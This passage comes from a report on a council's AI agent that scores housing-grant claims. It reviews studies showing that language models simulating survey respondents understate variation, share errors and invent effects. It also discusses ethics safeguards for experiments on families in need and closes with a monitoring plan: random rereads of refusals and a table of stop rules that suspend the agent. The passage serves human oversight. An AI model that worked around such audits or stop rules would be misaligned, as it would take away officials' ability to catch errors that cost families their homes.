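The deception is hard to avoid, because researchers can't test whether people would notice a flaw after warning them about it. The researchers can limit the harm by debriefing people the same day, giving a voucher to everyone who missed out on one because of the flaw, and letting people withdraw their answers. They should never run this test with housing grants, because a debriefing can't repair the wrong done to a family that loses a home after an official deliberately spoils its file.

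### Claimants played by language models

A council with only 60 refusals a round could have language models play the refused families and collect thousands of answers in an afternoon, but those answers may not show how many of the 60 real families will be furious. That number depends on how much the families' reactions vary. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites research in which such answers matched human averages but varied too little, and in which models made members of the same social group seem too much alike.

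In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026) worked out how many real people a simulation can replace. They count a model as worth 20 respondents if its estimates are, on average, as accurate as a poll of 20 people chosen at random. On polls from October and November 2026, sixteen models were each worth between 7 and 49 respondents.

Adding more models hardly helped, because they make the same mistakes. On older surveys, the best model, Claude Fable 5.2, provided as much information as 23 respondents, and all sixteen models together provided as much as 25. When the best model was wrong by more than five percentage points, the second best was wrong in the same direction 93% of the time. Ten thousand simulated families therefore provide far less information than ten thousand real ones, and agreement between two models doesn't show that either is right.

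An experiment measures the difference between two groups, which can be harder to simulate than an average. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, used three models to simulate 59,508 people from 62 countries in an experiment on climate messages. The simulated answers were about as close to the real ones as those from two standard statistical methods, but the errors in the messages' estimated effects were twice as large. The simulated people's actions also matched their beliefs too closely, with a correlation of 0.39 in one model's data compared with 0.11 in the human data. A real claimant who says she accepts a refusal may therefore be more likely to appeal anyway than a simulated one. The models were small and are now out of date, so the best current ones may do better.

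*Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) reports that models can recover an effect's direction but not reliably its size. If a simulation exaggerates an effect, a council that uses it to plan an experiment will recruit too few people. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), differently framed news stories shifted real people's opinions by 0.10 standard deviations, but shifted the opinions of one model's simulated people by 0.64. A council that relied on the simulated figure would recruit about 39 people per group, when it would need about 1,570 to detect the real effect.

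Models also show effects that don't exist. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison with 156 published experiments in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. But where people had shown no significant effect, models showed one in up to 83% of cases. A council that tested a new letter on models could easily conclude, wrongly, that it works. It might also misjudge support for a draw, since the older models in the kidney studies hardly ever chose at random, while the newer ones did so far more often than people.

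Hullman and colleagues think simulations are useful for exploring ideas, which researchers then test on people. A council could use simulated claimants to find confusing sentences in a letter, or to try out the survey before any family sees it. Researchers can also combine a small human sample with a large simulated one, using people's real answers to correct the model's errors. This requires fewer people than a purely human experiment, but how many fewer depends on how good the model is.

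### Experimenting on people in need

A family facing eviction may agree to anything the council asks, so the researchers should be separate from the officials who award grants. The invitation should say at the top that taking part can't affect the decision. An independent ethics committee should approve the plan. Refused applicants should be paid for their time, whatever they say about the council.

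The council has to send these families some letter, and if it sends everyone an untested one, every family is exposed to whatever is wrong with it. This is a good reason to compare two honest letters when nobody knows which is better, though some people will object to any experiment on families in this position. It doesn't justify sending a letter the council already believes is worse. If one version clearly helps more families find mistakes, the council should stop the comparison and send that version to everyone.

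The angriest families may be the least likely to fill in a survey, so a letter that discourages them from responding could appear to make people more content. The researchers should compare response rates between groups and use the council's records of corrections and appeals, which cover everyone.

### Watching the agent in use

Each round, the council should repeat the tests on invented files, ask refused families the same questions about acceptance, and reread a random sample of the refusals that nobody challenged. If officials read 30 of these refusals and find no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be almost 10%. They would need to find none in 300 to conclude that the rate is unlikely to be above 1%.

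The council should write down beforehand which results will make it stop. It has to choose the exact figures itself, but the rules might look like this:

| Result | What the council does |
|---|---|
| A change of name or document order moves families across a line more often than a second reading does | Keeps the agent away from real files until the supplier fixes it |
| Adding the document that a letter called missing doesn't change the points | Stops sending letters and has officials check the round |
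| People who can inspect a planted flaw accept the decision as readily as those who can't | Doesn't let the agent explain refusals or discuss them with claimants |
| More than one in 20 unchallenged refusals contains an error that changed the result | Suspends automatic scoring and rereads every refusal |
| Appeals fall but the errors found on rereading do not | Goes back to the previous letter |

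Frequent checks will produce some false alarms. If the council ran one test at the 5% level in each of 14 rounds, it would have about a 51% chance of at least one alarm when nothing was wrong. It would still do better to keep the sensitive test than to demand stronger evidence, because a family can lose its home over a missed fault, while officials can resolve a false alarm with a few days of rereading. When the test goes off, the council should pause the letters while officials find out whether the fault is real.

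The table doesn't include low acceptance. If families dislike the draw even though the files are accurate, the record is open and successful appeals change the result, the council should ask the families what they object to and answer in public. It shouldn't replace a procedure they have good reason to accept with one they merely like more.
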